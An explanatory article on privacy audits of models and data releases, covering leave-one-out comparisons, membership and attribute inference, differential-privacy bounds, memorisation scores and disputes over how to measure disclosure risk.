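# Leave-One-Out and Holdout Tests in Privacy Audits

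## What a privacy audit asks

A privacy audit tests how much a trained model or a published dataset reveals about the people whose records went into it. Organisations run these audits before release, and regulators can use the results as evidence. Auditing is difficult because any useful model also reveals things about people in general, including people who never contributed a record.

Suppose a company trains a model on a table of people and their professions, and the model then correctly predicts that one named construction worker in the table is male. If 98% of construction workers are men, the same prediction would be correct for almost any of them. Has the model revealed anything about this person?

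A prediction alone doesn't show whether a model has leaked private information. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis (2025) shows how much the answer depends on the baseline, using the example of predicting whether someone in the building trade is a man. Someone who knows only that half of all people are men will guess right 50% of the time, so a 98% success rate looks like a serious leak. But someone who knows that almost everyone in the trade is a man will guess right 98% of the time without any model, and compared with that baseline the model has added nothing.

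Auditors want to compare the model with one trained on the same data minus this one worker, since training on a dataset can hardly violate the privacy of someone who is not in it. The leave-one-out effect is the change that results from removing the records of the person under test, called the target, and keeping everything else the same. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe this as a game in which an adversary sees a model and tries to work out whether its training data included the target. If the model predicts "male" with or without the worker's record, it has revealed a fact about construction workers. Now suppose the worker is a woman, and the model predicts "female" when her record is in the data and "male" when it is not. The correct answer came from her record, so the model has revealed something about her.

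### What auditors examine and what they can see

Auditors examine data releases as well as trained models. Francis lists three forms of release: a single table, such as a synthetic dataset (artificial records that imitate the statistics of the real ones); a collection of tables or statistics; or an interface that answers queries. The US Census Bureau's block tables are a well-known case. They count residents by attributes such as age, sex and race in areas that may hold a few people or a few hundred. Francis and Wagner (2024) discuss these tables at length in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*.

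The auditor may work for the organisation that holds the data or come from outside. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes an auditing toolkit that Meta developed and published. In the European Union, the result can have legal weight because the General Data Protection Regulation applies only to personal data, so a developer may want to show that a model is anonymous. Slides from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) list internal or external audits, and resistance to membership and attribute inference, among the factors that help authorities assess such a claim. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for public comment from 8 July to 30 October 2026.

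An auditor usually knows far more than an outside attacker. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) places audits during development and attacks after deployment, and gives the auditor the original dataset and the best threshold for the attack. The auditor can therefore check whether each guess is correct. This is a harsher test than most outsiders could run, but it covers only the attacks the auditor tries.

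Access to the model varies, and the terms for it are inconsistent. Strobel and Shokri call access white-box when the attacker has the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) and black-box when the attacker sees only its predictions. *Beyond Membership* (2025) reserves "white-box" for adversaries who can read the intermediate models that training passes through, and uses "hidden-state" for those who can read only the final one. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) drops both older terms because of such inconsistencies. Its threat models instead specify whether the auditor sees the intermediate models. They also specify whether the auditor may alter only a record's raw input, such as the pixels of an image, or may also target the gradient, through which the record changes the parameters. These details are worth checking in any audit report, since Chen,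 Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* that the measured success of an attack depends heavily on the access it assumes and on the metric.

### Guessing membership and guessing attributes

Membership inference means guessing whether a given record was in the underlying data. People whose records were in it are members, and everyone else is a non-member. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the attack to machine learning and gives a medical example of the harm. Suppose a hospital trains a model to choose drug doses, using only patients with HIV. An attacker who knows a man's age, weight and dose enters his age and weight, and the model assigns 99% probability to the dose he takes. For patients outside the training data, it tends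 to assign about 70% to the correct dose, so the attacker guesses that the man is a member. If the guess is right, the attacker has learned that the man has HIV.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership*, doubt that membership attacks disclose much about people in practice. When the training data cover only part of a population, they argue, someone else may match everything the attacker knows about a person, who can then plausibly deny that the record is theirs. When the data cover the whole population, membership reveals nothing new. They apply a strict standard by counting only unequivocal disclosures, and an employer or insurer might act on much less. Their argument also concerns what an outsider can establish about a person. An auditor already knows who the members are and can use the same attack to test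 whether the model behaves differently on its training records.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows some attributes of the target and uses a model or data release to guess another. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, give the example of an attacker who has part of a patient's medical record and wants the patient's genotype. A common method is to run the model on the record with each possible value of the missing attribute, then pick the value that makes the model most confident of the outcome the attacker already knows. If the model gives the patient's actual dose 80% confidence with gene variant A and 55% with variant B, the attacker guesses A.

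This resembles the construction worker example, because variant A may be associated with that dose across the whole population. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared earlier attacks of this kind with imputation, which fills gaps in a record using patterns in other records, and found that the attacks revealed no more than imputation did. The paper's own white-box attacks did identify some records that imputation would have missed. But the paper compares guessing with the model to guessing without it, and a poorly informed attacker can learn a great deal about a population from a model without singling out anyone in the training data.

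### Overfitting

Membership inference exploits differences between a model's behaviour on members and on non-members. The most common source of these differences is overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training records better than new records from the same population. The generalisation gap measures overfitting as the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, where a higher loss means a worse prediction.

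Melis and colleagues trained an image classifier on about 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The classifier labelled 96.87% of its training pictures and 84.77% of the test pictures correctly. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average loss is 0.0313 on the training pictures and 0.1523 on the test pictures, a gap of 0.121, or about 12 percentage points. Jebreel and colleagues count a model as overfitted once this gap in accuracy exceeds 10 points, a limit they regard as generous.

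A gap of this size is enough for a crude attack that guesses "member" when the classifier gets a picture right and "non-member" when it gets one wrong. The guess is correct for 96.87% of members and 15.23% of non-members, or 56% overall if the two groups are equal in size. Melis and colleagues ran a far more elaborate attack using seven reference models, which the auditor trains with known membership for comparison, and reached 57.4%.

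A small gap between training and holdout performance does not show that a model is private. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. They constructed a malicious training procedure whose models generalise almost as well as ordinary ones but reveal exactly which records were used in training. The gap is also an average, so it can be small even when a model memorises some records. If a model memorises ten records out of 10,000 and treats the rest like new records, those ten can add at most 0.001 to the accuracy gap.

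### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a limit on what any one person's data can do to the output. It is a property of the procedure that produces a model or release, and the procedure has to involve some randomness. Call the procedure M. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in that one of them includes a certain person's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, in every such case,

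Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small slack δ. The factor is about 1.11 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε = 1. At ε = 1, an outcome that has a 10% chance without the person can have at most a 27% chance with them, if δ is negligible. Some authors, including Yeom and colleagues, instead form D′ by replacing one record in D. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy successfully, but a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to judge.

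The definition bounds a leave-one-out effect for every possible dataset and every possible person. An audit measures that effect on the data at hand, with the attack at hand, so it can only show that ε is at least some value. The calculation is short. Let S be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to say "member". The probability of S when the target is in the data is the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members whom the attack labels as members. The probability of S when the target is absent is the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members whom it wrongly labels as members. The definition then requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and hence

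ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

An attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% implies ε ≥ ln 10, about 2.3, when δ is negligible. If the developer promised ε = 1, the promise is false, provided the auditor tested enough records to rule out chance. If the audit had instead given a lower bound of 0.5, it would not have confirmed the promise, because a better attack, or a dataset that included a more unusual person, might give a higher bound.

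### Precision, recall and the base rate

An attacker who has just labelled someone a member cares about precision, the share of positive guesses that are right. Recall is the share of true cases that the attacker finds, which for membership is the same as the true positive rate (TPR). In attribute inference, an attacker may guess about only a few people, so Francis and Wagner also use a prediction rate, the share of targets on whom the attacker makes a guess. Some measures of attribute inference call that share recall.

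Unlike the TPR and FPR, precision depends on what proportion of the people tested are members. Francis and Wagner illustrate this with an attack on 2,000 people that flags every member and 5% of non-members. The table adds a case in which 10% of the people are members.

| Share who are members | Members, all flagged | Non-members | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 / 1,050 ≈ 95% |
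| 10% | 200 | 1,800 | 90 | 200 / 290 ≈ 69% |
| 1% | 20 | 1,980 | 99 | 20 / 119 ≈ 17% |

The attack is the same in every row. In the last one, five out of six people whom it flags were never in the data. With p for the share of members, the general formula is

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR).

Jebreel and colleagues ask for a precision of at least 95% when p is 10%. Even an attack that finds every member would then need an FPR below about 0.6%, and one that finds a tenth of them would need one below about 0.06%. Researchers therefore increasingly report the TPR at a very low FPR and pay less attention to overall accuracy.

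Most published attacks report results on equal numbers of members and non-members. Francis and Wagner accept this as a way to compare attacks but object to it as a measure of risk. Shokri and colleagues, for example, reported over 70% accuracy against a model trained on 10,000 Texas hospital records. Francis and Wagner estimate that an attacker who knew which hospitals had supplied the data would face about 30 non-members for every member. They read from a later study's curves that the attack finds about 10% of members at an FPR of 1%. This gives a precision of 91% on balanced groups, but 25% with 30 non-members per member. The same attack would have even lower precision for an attacker who knew only that the records came from Texas.

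## Why a person who is not in the data sets the baseline

The leave-one-out comparison treats people who never contributed a record as the standard of good privacy. The argument for doing so has three steps.

1. A dataset does not breach the privacy of someone who is absent from it and independent of the people in it.
2. So if an attacker could have inferred something about a member without that member's records, the inference is not due to the member's participation.
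3. So the member's loss of privacy is the difference between what an attacker can infer with the records and without them.

Francis and Wagner regard the opening premise as well established and base their method for measuring attribute inference on it. "Independent" here means that the participants' records give an attacker who already knows the general pattern no further clue about the outsider. A smoker who never joined a cancer study can meet this condition, even though tobacco does much the same damage to all smokers, including those in the study. The condition would fail if the outsider's identical twin were in the study, because the twin's record would reveal more about the outsider than the general pattern does.

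In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) justify using a person's absence from the data as the baseline by noting that anyone can decline to take part in a survey or send back a blank form. If a woman considers that enough to protect her privacy, then what would happen if she did so is a fair baseline for her.

### Terry Gross's height

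In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger guarantee, that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that no useful database can meet a formal version of this goal, because attackers may combine what the database reveals with other information.

In Dwork's illustration, a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and an attacker has heard that a woman named Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the database puts that average at 5 feet 6 inches, the attacker learns that she is 5 feet 4 inches tall. Without the database, the attacker would have learned very little from the remark.

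The proof generalizes this. A secret about someone is encrypted with a key made from facts that the database reveals and the attacker did not know. The encrypted message is useless by itself, but anyone who consults the database can decrypt it. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this as long as they stay roughly accurate. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that such an attacker is "arguably contrived", but conclude that a useful database cannot rule out every disclosure.

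The attack works whether or not Terry Gross is in the database. Suppose she is one of 10,000 women behind the Lithuanian average. Removing her raises the average by 2/9,999 of an inch, or about 0.0002 inches, and the attacker still gets her height right. If there were only five women, removing her would raise it by half an inch. With 10,000 women, the attacker learns her height from the database, but her own record contributes almost nothing. Dwork therefore gave up the absolute guarantee and proposed differential privacy, which limits only the risk that a person's own participation adds.

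### The smoker and the cancer study

Jarmin and colleagues describe a large American study from the 1950s to the 1970s that established the link between smoking and cancer. Insurers may have raised smokers' premiums as a result. A smoker who never took part could also pay more. The study had no record of her, so anything an insurer infers about her cancer risk comes from general knowledge about smokers.

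If a smoker took part in the study, the insurer's inference about her could come from the general finding that smoking causes cancer, from any trace her own record left in the published results, or from both. The leave-one-out comparison separates the two by removing her record. The study still finds that smoking causes cancer, so any change in what the insurer can infer about her must come from the trace.

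*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a dispute about the US census. Kenny and colleagues used census data, surnames and addresses to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were about as accurate with a differentially private version of the census data as with the 2010 data. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

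Bun and colleagues reply that the predictor captures a relationship between name, place and ethnicity across the population. A voter who moves across the country or changes her name may get a different prediction. They compare this with telling Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker, that he has a raised risk of cancer, a risk that researchers worked out before he was born. To call that a breach of his privacy, they write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

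This answers Kenny and colleagues' inference, but accurate predictions don't show that the census data are safe either. Most of the voters were presumably in the census, so testing whether their own records mattered would require comparing the predictions with those made from census data that left them out. Jarmin and colleagues similarly compare the distinction to the gap between a model's accuracy on people outside its training data and its accuracy on the training data itself.

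### Three measures of disclosure risk

Jarmin and colleagues compare three ways to measure what a release discloses. Let s be the target's sensitive attribute, A the attacker's knowledge from other sources, and R the release.

- **Absolute risk** is the attacker's final confidence in the right answer, P(s | A, R).
- **A prior-to-posterior comparison** sets this against the attacker's confidence before the release, P(s | A).
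- **A counterfactual comparison** sets P(s | A, R) against P(s | A, R′), where R′ is what the data holder would have released without the target's record.

Each measure has a medical analogy. Absolute risk is like a patient's chance of dying within some number of months. The prior-to-posterior comparison is like the change in that chance from before a treatment to after it. The counterfactual comparison is like a clinical trial, which compares patients who got the medicine with patients who got a placebo.

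The measures give different results for Montana, where 89% of the population in 2010 was "White Alone", the census category for people who report White and no other race. Suppose an attacker knows nothing about Montana and starts by assuming the figure is 70%. The table gives the attacker's confidence in the correct answer in three cases. The 89% and the remaining 11% come from the census; the other starting figures are invented.

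| Correct guess | Absolute risk | Before → after the release | Without → with the target's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Montana resident is White Alone | 89% | 70% → 89% | 89% → 89% |
| A neighbour's race, when the release is only a very noisy national headcount | 99% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% |
| The only resident of a Montana census block is not White Alone, when the release gives exact counts for the block | 100% | 30% → 100% | 11% → 100% |

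Absolute risk is high in every row, even for the neighbour, about whom the release reveals nothing. An agency that used this measure would have to withhold the racial make-up of Montana and of many smaller places. Jarmin and colleagues point out that even this might not work. Anyone who knew that the agency withheld figures for homogeneous areas could guess an area's majority group from the missing figures, so the agency would have to withhold other figures to hide why those were missing.

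The prior-to-posterior comparison finds no privacy violation in the noisy headcount, but it still finds one for the ordinary Montana resident. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) raises the general objection that this comparison counts anything learned from a release as a privacy violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. One remedy is to imagine an attacker who already knows the true pattern. That attacker starts at 89% and learns nothing more about the ordinary resident. But the true pattern is usually unknown, even to the agency that holds the data.

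Only the last row shows a counterfactual effect, because the female construction worker's record changed the model's guess. Without it, the attacker would rely on the state's figures and assign the true answer a probability of 11%. The counterfactual measure protects the ways a person differs from the surrounding population.

Jarmin and colleagues score the measures against 13 requirements. They find working examples of the counterfactual approach for nine and of the prior-to-posterior approach for eight. Only the counterfactual approach has one for composition, which lets an agency calculate a limit on the combined risk of several releases from separate analyses of each. Absolute risk meets three requirements, or one if the attacker must also work out which record belongs to the target. No measure can meet all 13, because data that gave accurate answers to unlimited questions would amount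 to the confidential records themselves.

These scores depend on the choice of requirements. One requirement is that a measure should not count general inference as a breach, and a defender of absolute risk would dispute that. Most of the paper's authors worked at the Census Bureau, which had already adopted differential privacy, though they wrote on their own behalf.

The counterfactual measure also leaves open what "without the target's record" means. For the 2020 census, the bureau published exact state population totals, which would change if anyone disappeared from the count. Jarmin and colleagues therefore imagine a person who reports the correct state but can alter every other answer. An audit using this comparison would treat the person's state as public and measure the exposure of the other answers.

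### The case for absolute risk

People who worry about an illness want to know how likely they are to die of it. If the chance is tiny, even a large relative increase may not bother them, whereas a small increase may matter a great deal if the chance is already high. Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing data privacy and usability in the federal statistical system*, argue that people should think about disclosure in the same way. They use Bayes' theorem to write the absolute risk as

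risk after release = risk before release × relative change.

A release that doubles an attacker's confidence might raise it from 0.01% to 0.02%, or from 45% to 90%. A person has far more reason to object to the second increase. Differential privacy limits the relative change and makes no assumption about the attacker's initial confidence, so it cannot guarantee that the final risk is low. Hotz and colleagues cite simulations by McClure and Reiter in which the relative risk was low but the absolute risk stayed high. They also cite examples by Muralidhar and colleagues, all with ε set to 1, in which the share of records that could be matched correctly ranged from 0.03% to 12%, depending on where the noise was added.

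Their larger concern is that privacy protection can limit research by making data less accurate. They want agencies to weigh the expected harm from disclosure against the value of the research that accurate data make possible, and calculating that harm requires the actual probability of disclosure.

Jarmin and colleagues answer with the same medical analogy. A patient deciding whether to have a treatment asks how it would change their chance of dying. Just as a high chance of dying anyway is no argument against the treatment, what a neighbour already knows is no argument against publishing a headcount. Jarmin and colleagues accept part of the criticism, agreeing that a tenfold rise in an attacker's confidence may be acceptable from a starting point of 0.0001 but less acceptable from a higher one.

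Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues (2024) continued the dispute in *The key role of absolute risk in the disclosure risk assessment*. The US National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) describes both absolute and relative risk as useful, and notes that the data producer can control relative risk.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two comparisons. Hotz and colleagues treat the ratio in differential privacy, which compares releases with and without the target's record, as the ratio of an attacker's confidence after the release to the confidence before it. The two ratios match if the attacker already knows everyone else's records, because the attacker would then learn nothing from a release without the target. They don't match for an attacker who is new to Montana, whose confidence rises from 70% to 89% although no single resident's record makes any difference.

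The counterfactual measure is the right one for an auditor who wants to know whether including a person's records exposed that person. Deciding whether to publish the data also requires knowing how likely the disclosure is and how much harm it would do, as Hotz and colleagues rightly argue.

### Harm to people outside the data

The smoker who stayed out of the study may still face a higher premium. Francis and Wagner accept that this is a harm but deny that the dataset has violated the smoker's privacy. Jarmin and colleagues likewise say that general inferences can be harmful, but that the system for protecting confidential records is the wrong place to deal with those harms. They imagine the Census Bureau discovering that the main users of one of its products are foreign intelligence agencies trying to manipulate US elections. They say the bureau would probably stop releasing the product,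 but as a policy decision, since no confidential record had leaked.

Others count more kinds of inference as a loss of privacy. Dalenius's goal would rule out the insurer's inference, because the insurer learned something about the smoker that it could not have learned without the data. Kenny and colleagues treated accurate predictions of race as a sign of weak privacy protection. Hotz and colleagues favour a measure that does not subtract what an attacker learned from general patterns. The natural reason for this view is that people are affected by what others find out about them, whoever's records it came from. For example, Terry Gross's height is just as exposed when other women's records reveal it.

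This is partly a disagreement about what "privacy" means. If it means control over what others can find out about you, the outside smoker is a counterexample to the opening premise. If it means control over what happens to the records you hand over, the premise is close to true by definition. A leave-one-out audit uses the narrower second meaning, which suits a test of how a model or release has handled people's records. A good result doesn't show that people have privacy in the first sense.

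The next step of the argument has a gap even on the narrower meaning, because an inference can depend entirely on a group's participation while barely depending on any one person's. For example, the finding that smoking causes cancer came from the participants' records together, and no single record was responsible for it. This seems harmless in a study of many thousands of people, but much less so in a group of ten.

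### Ten people with the same diagnosis

Suppose a dataset shows that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one postcode have cancer. An attacker who knows that a man fits this description learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his. Jarmin and colleagues, who give this example, say the release has breached the men's confidentiality.

When an auditor leaves one man out, a simple model fitted to the other nine records will predict that he has cancer, because the other nine men all have it. The attack therefore guesses correctly with or without his record. The same is true for each of the other men, so the leave-one-out effect is zero for all ten, although the release has exposed every one of them.

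A finer measure would show some effect from the tenth man's record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives him a (9 + 1) / (9 + 2) chance of having cancer, or about 91%, based on the other nine cases. With his own record in the data the figure is 100%, so his record adds nine percentage points. But an attacker who treats the other nine cases as coincidence might start from a general rate of, say, 1%, in which case the tenth man's record adds 99 points. The size of the effect depends on whether nine cases are good evidence about a tenth. Jarmin and colleagues think that an inference from such a small group probably does not generalise.

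The opening premise also fails here, at least for an attacker who takes the nine cases as evidence. The missing man is not independent of the other nine, because their records give a clue about him that the general cancer rate does not. He also could not have protected himself by staying out of the data, and his absence was treated as a fair baseline because it was supposed to protect him.

Differential privacy rules out publishing the exact count. The count is ten with the man's record and nine without it, so an attacker who knew about the other nine could tell the two cases apart with certainty. No finite ε allows that. Adding noise satisfies the definition but may not protect the group. The standard method for a count adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. At ε = 1, the published figure will usually be between eight and twelve, and an attacker who knows that ten men fit the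 description can still infer that most or all of them have cancer. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 14, so the attacker learns little about whether all ten men have cancer or none do.

Dwork and Naor's general rule is that if one person's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, c people's data can change it by a factor of at most e^(cε). For ten people, this limit is about 2.7 at ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 at ε = 1. They expect the protection to weaken as groups grow, because statistics are released to reveal facts about large groups.

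Removing all ten men at once gives a result closer to the conclusion of Jarmin and colleagues. With no such men left in the data, the attacker has to use a wider population, perhaps other men in their forties, and estimates a 1% chance of cancer. Putting the group back raises the estimate to 100%.

Auditors should not always remove the whole group. If they removed every smoker from the cancer study, the link between smoking and cancer would disappear from the data, and the comparison would count learning about that link as a breach. The choice depends on whether the pattern would hold for a new person of the same description, as it does for smokers. Testing this for the ten men would require an eleventh, and there isn't one if the dataset is a full census of the postcode. An auditor then has to judge whether the men are likely to share a cause. If a contaminated well gave them cancer, for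 example, the pattern would extend to anyone else who drank from it, and part of the inference would be general knowledge.

### Inference in European guidance

In Opinion 05/2014, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European data-protection authorities that preceded the EDPB, treated inference as a separate risk and made it one of three tests of anonymisation. It defined inference as the possibility of deducing the value of one attribute from others "with significant probability". Francis and Wagner report that its main example is a group of people who share both the attributes an attacker knows and the same secret value, as the ten men with cancer do.

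The Working Party gave no figure for "significant", so it is unclear whether an 89% chance of guessing a Montana resident's race would count. The Working Party accepted that uncertainty can protect people, for example when an anonymisation method swaps values between records and an attacker can no longer be sure of an inference. Francis and Wagner take this as support for a baseline under which a release is anonymous if attackers can infer no more about its members than about people outside it. That goes further than the passages they quote, which do not compare members with outsiders.

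Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, is insignificant. Like the counterfactual argument, this standard focuses on people whose data went into the model. But an insignificant likelihood is a level of risk, which is closer to the measure that Hotz and colleagues prefer.

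The outside smoker may have a claim under the same law, but against the insurer. The General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. By that definition, an insurer's recorded prediction about a named smoker would seem to be the smoker's personal data, even if the prediction is based on an anonymous study that never included them.

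## The effect of one person's records on a model

To quantify what one person's records reveal, an auditor has to choose what to measure and allow for chance. Most training procedures start from random parameters and go through the records in random order, so two models trained on identical data still differ. If an auditor trained one model with that person's records and one without, the difference between them might come entirely from this randomness.

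The auditor therefore compares averages over many training runs. Let D be the full dataset, D∖z the same dataset without the target's records z, and A the training procedure. Let g be the quantity that the auditor measures on a finished model, such as its loss on the target's record. The leave-one-out effect is

average of g(A(D)) − average of g(A(D∖z)),

where both averages run over the randomness of training.

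### Feldman's memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used a very simple g, which is 1 if the model predicts the record's label correctly and 0 if it does not. The memorisation score of a record z is then

mem(z) = Pr[a model trained on D predicts z's label] − Pr[a model trained on D∖z predicts z's label].

Take the construction workers again, with sex as the label. The probabilities are invented.

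| Record | Correct when trained with it | Correct when trained without it | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| A male colleague | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Models trained on the full data predict both workers' labels correctly equally often, but they memorise only the woman's label, because the other men's records are enough to predict the man's. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score exceeds some fixed level, such as 0.5. The score is negative if including a record makes the model less likely to predict its label correctly, though this should be rare in practice. The average score over records and datasets almost exactly equals the generalisation gap.

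The score describes the training procedure rather than any single model. One in five models trained without the woman's record still predicts "female", so a correct prediction from one released model does not prove that her record caused the prediction.

Feldman introduced the score to explain why accurate models memorise. Large datasets contain many small subgroups, some with only one example. Memorising that example improves accuracy if the subgroup is common enough to appear again, but not if the example is an outlier. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a model has to memorise both kinds to be as accurate as possible. In one of Feldman's calculations, 50,000 records come from 50,000 possible subgroups, a few common and most rare. About 17% of the records are the only example of their subgroup. A model that fits none of these has an error rate about 7 percentage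 points higher than that of the best possible model, which is about 15%.

Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, reject the older habit of equating memorisation with overfitting, because memorising a rare record can improve predictions for new people. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, want researchers to separate unusual but valid records from mislabelled ones, since only the valid ones are worth memorising. This distinction matters for accuracy but much less for privacy, because the woman's record is exposed whether or not memorising it improves the model's predictions for other women.

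### The membership game

In its leave-one-out version, the game between auditor and attacker goes as follows.

1. The auditor chooses a dataset and a target.
2. A fair coin decides whether the target's records go into the dataset.
3. The auditor trains a model on the result.
4. The attacker, who knows the target's records and can examine the model, guesses whether they went in.
5. The auditor repeats the game with new coin flips and new training runs, and records how often the attacker is right.

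Yeom and colleagues measure the attacker's success by the advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right. If a fair coin decides whether the attacker is shown a member or a non-member of the training set, the advantage also equals twice the accuracy, minus one.

The memorisation score equals the advantage of a crude attack that guesses "member" whenever the model gets the label right. Against the woman, this attack has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20, which gives it an advantage of 0.75 and an accuracy of 87.5%. Against her male colleague, its advantage is 0.01 and its accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than chance.

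When δ is negligible, the two rates also give a lower bound on ε, which for the woman is ln(0.95/0.20), or about 1.56. The definition of differential privacy covers every outcome, so the auditor can also apply it to guesses of "non-member". The attacker makes that guess 80% of the time when her record is absent and 5% of the time when it is present, which gives ε ≥ ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.77. If the developer had promised ε = 2, only this second calculation would have shown that the promise was false. The man's record gives a bound of 0.18, from ln(0.06/0.05).

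Yeom and colleagues proved that a promised ε limits the advantage to at most e^ε − 1. This limit is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 1 it is 1.72, which is no restriction because the advantage can never exceed 1. Applying the definition of differential privacy to "member" and "non-member" guesses together gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46 at ε = 1.

Advantage is a poor guide to ε when an attack rarely classifies records as members. An attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1% has an advantage of 9 percentage points, and so does one with a TPR of 54% and an FPR of 45%. An audit that reported only advantage would treat the two as equally harmful, but the bound on ε is 2.3 for the first and 0.18 for the second.

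All these bounds require exact rates. In practice, the auditor estimates the rates from a limited number of training runs and has to allow for chance. *Beyond Membership* uses the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put confidence limits on a proportion. Suppose the attacker says "member" in 100 of 1,000 runs with the target and in 10 of 1,000 runs without it. The raw rates give a bound of 2.3, but with 95% confidence the auditor can claim only about 1.5.

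### Comparing whole output distributions

Feldman's score measures only whether the predicted label is right, but most models also output a confidence level. Suppose models trained with and without a target's record always predict the right label, with the following spread of confidence.

| Confidence in the right label | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models trained with the record | 10% | 80% | 10% |
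| Share of models trained without it | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The memorisation score is zero and the average confidence is 75% in both rows, so neither measure shows a difference. But an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the confidence is 75% has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, for an advantage of 0.6.

In *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) define leave-one-out distinguishability as the statistical distance between the distribution of a model's outputs when it is trained with the target's records and the distribution when it is trained without them. The records can be a single row or a group, and the auditor chooses which inputs to test the model on. If the distance is the difference between the average rates of correct prediction, the measure reduces to Feldman's score.

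Ye and colleagues mainly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is with the record than without it. In the example it is 0.83, and it would be zero if the rows matched. Another choice is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the rows. Here that is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, the same as the attacker's advantage. Azize and Basu (2024) prove in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* that the best possible attack always has an advantage equal to this distance. The distance therefore limits the advantage of any attacker who sees the same outputs, while testing a single attack measures only that attack's advantage.

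Estimating distributions by retraining requires many models. Ye and colleagues instead calculate the distance between distributions using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates the behaviour of very wide neural networks. Their results correlated strongly with the success of real membership attacks on trained networks. Ye and colleagues also found that a model usually reveals most about a removed record when queried on that record or a nearly identical one. This supports the common practice of testing a model on the target's own record.

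### Counterfactual memorisation in text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's score to language models, which have no single label to predict. They measured accuracy as the share of a document's tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly from the text before them. Counterfactual memorisation is the average accuracy on a document of models trained with it, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it.

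"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" trained 400 models for each of three collections of about two million web pages, news stories or Wikipedia articles. Instead of removing one document at a time, it trained each model on a random quarter of the collection. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in the collection.

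A press announcement printed in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A formulaic notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the collection contained near-copies with other company names and dates. Unusual material, such as tables, lists and text in several languages, generally scored highest. The hardest documents scored low, since even models trained on them couldn't predict them.

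So a low score can mean that the model never learned a text, or that it learned the text from other documents. Older tests, which check whether a model can reproduce a passage, pick up the formulaic notices too. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) measures how much this matters. A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name, so the paper compares the probability of an ending after its own opening with its average probability after randomly chosen openings. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that the older test would count as memorised were statistically common.

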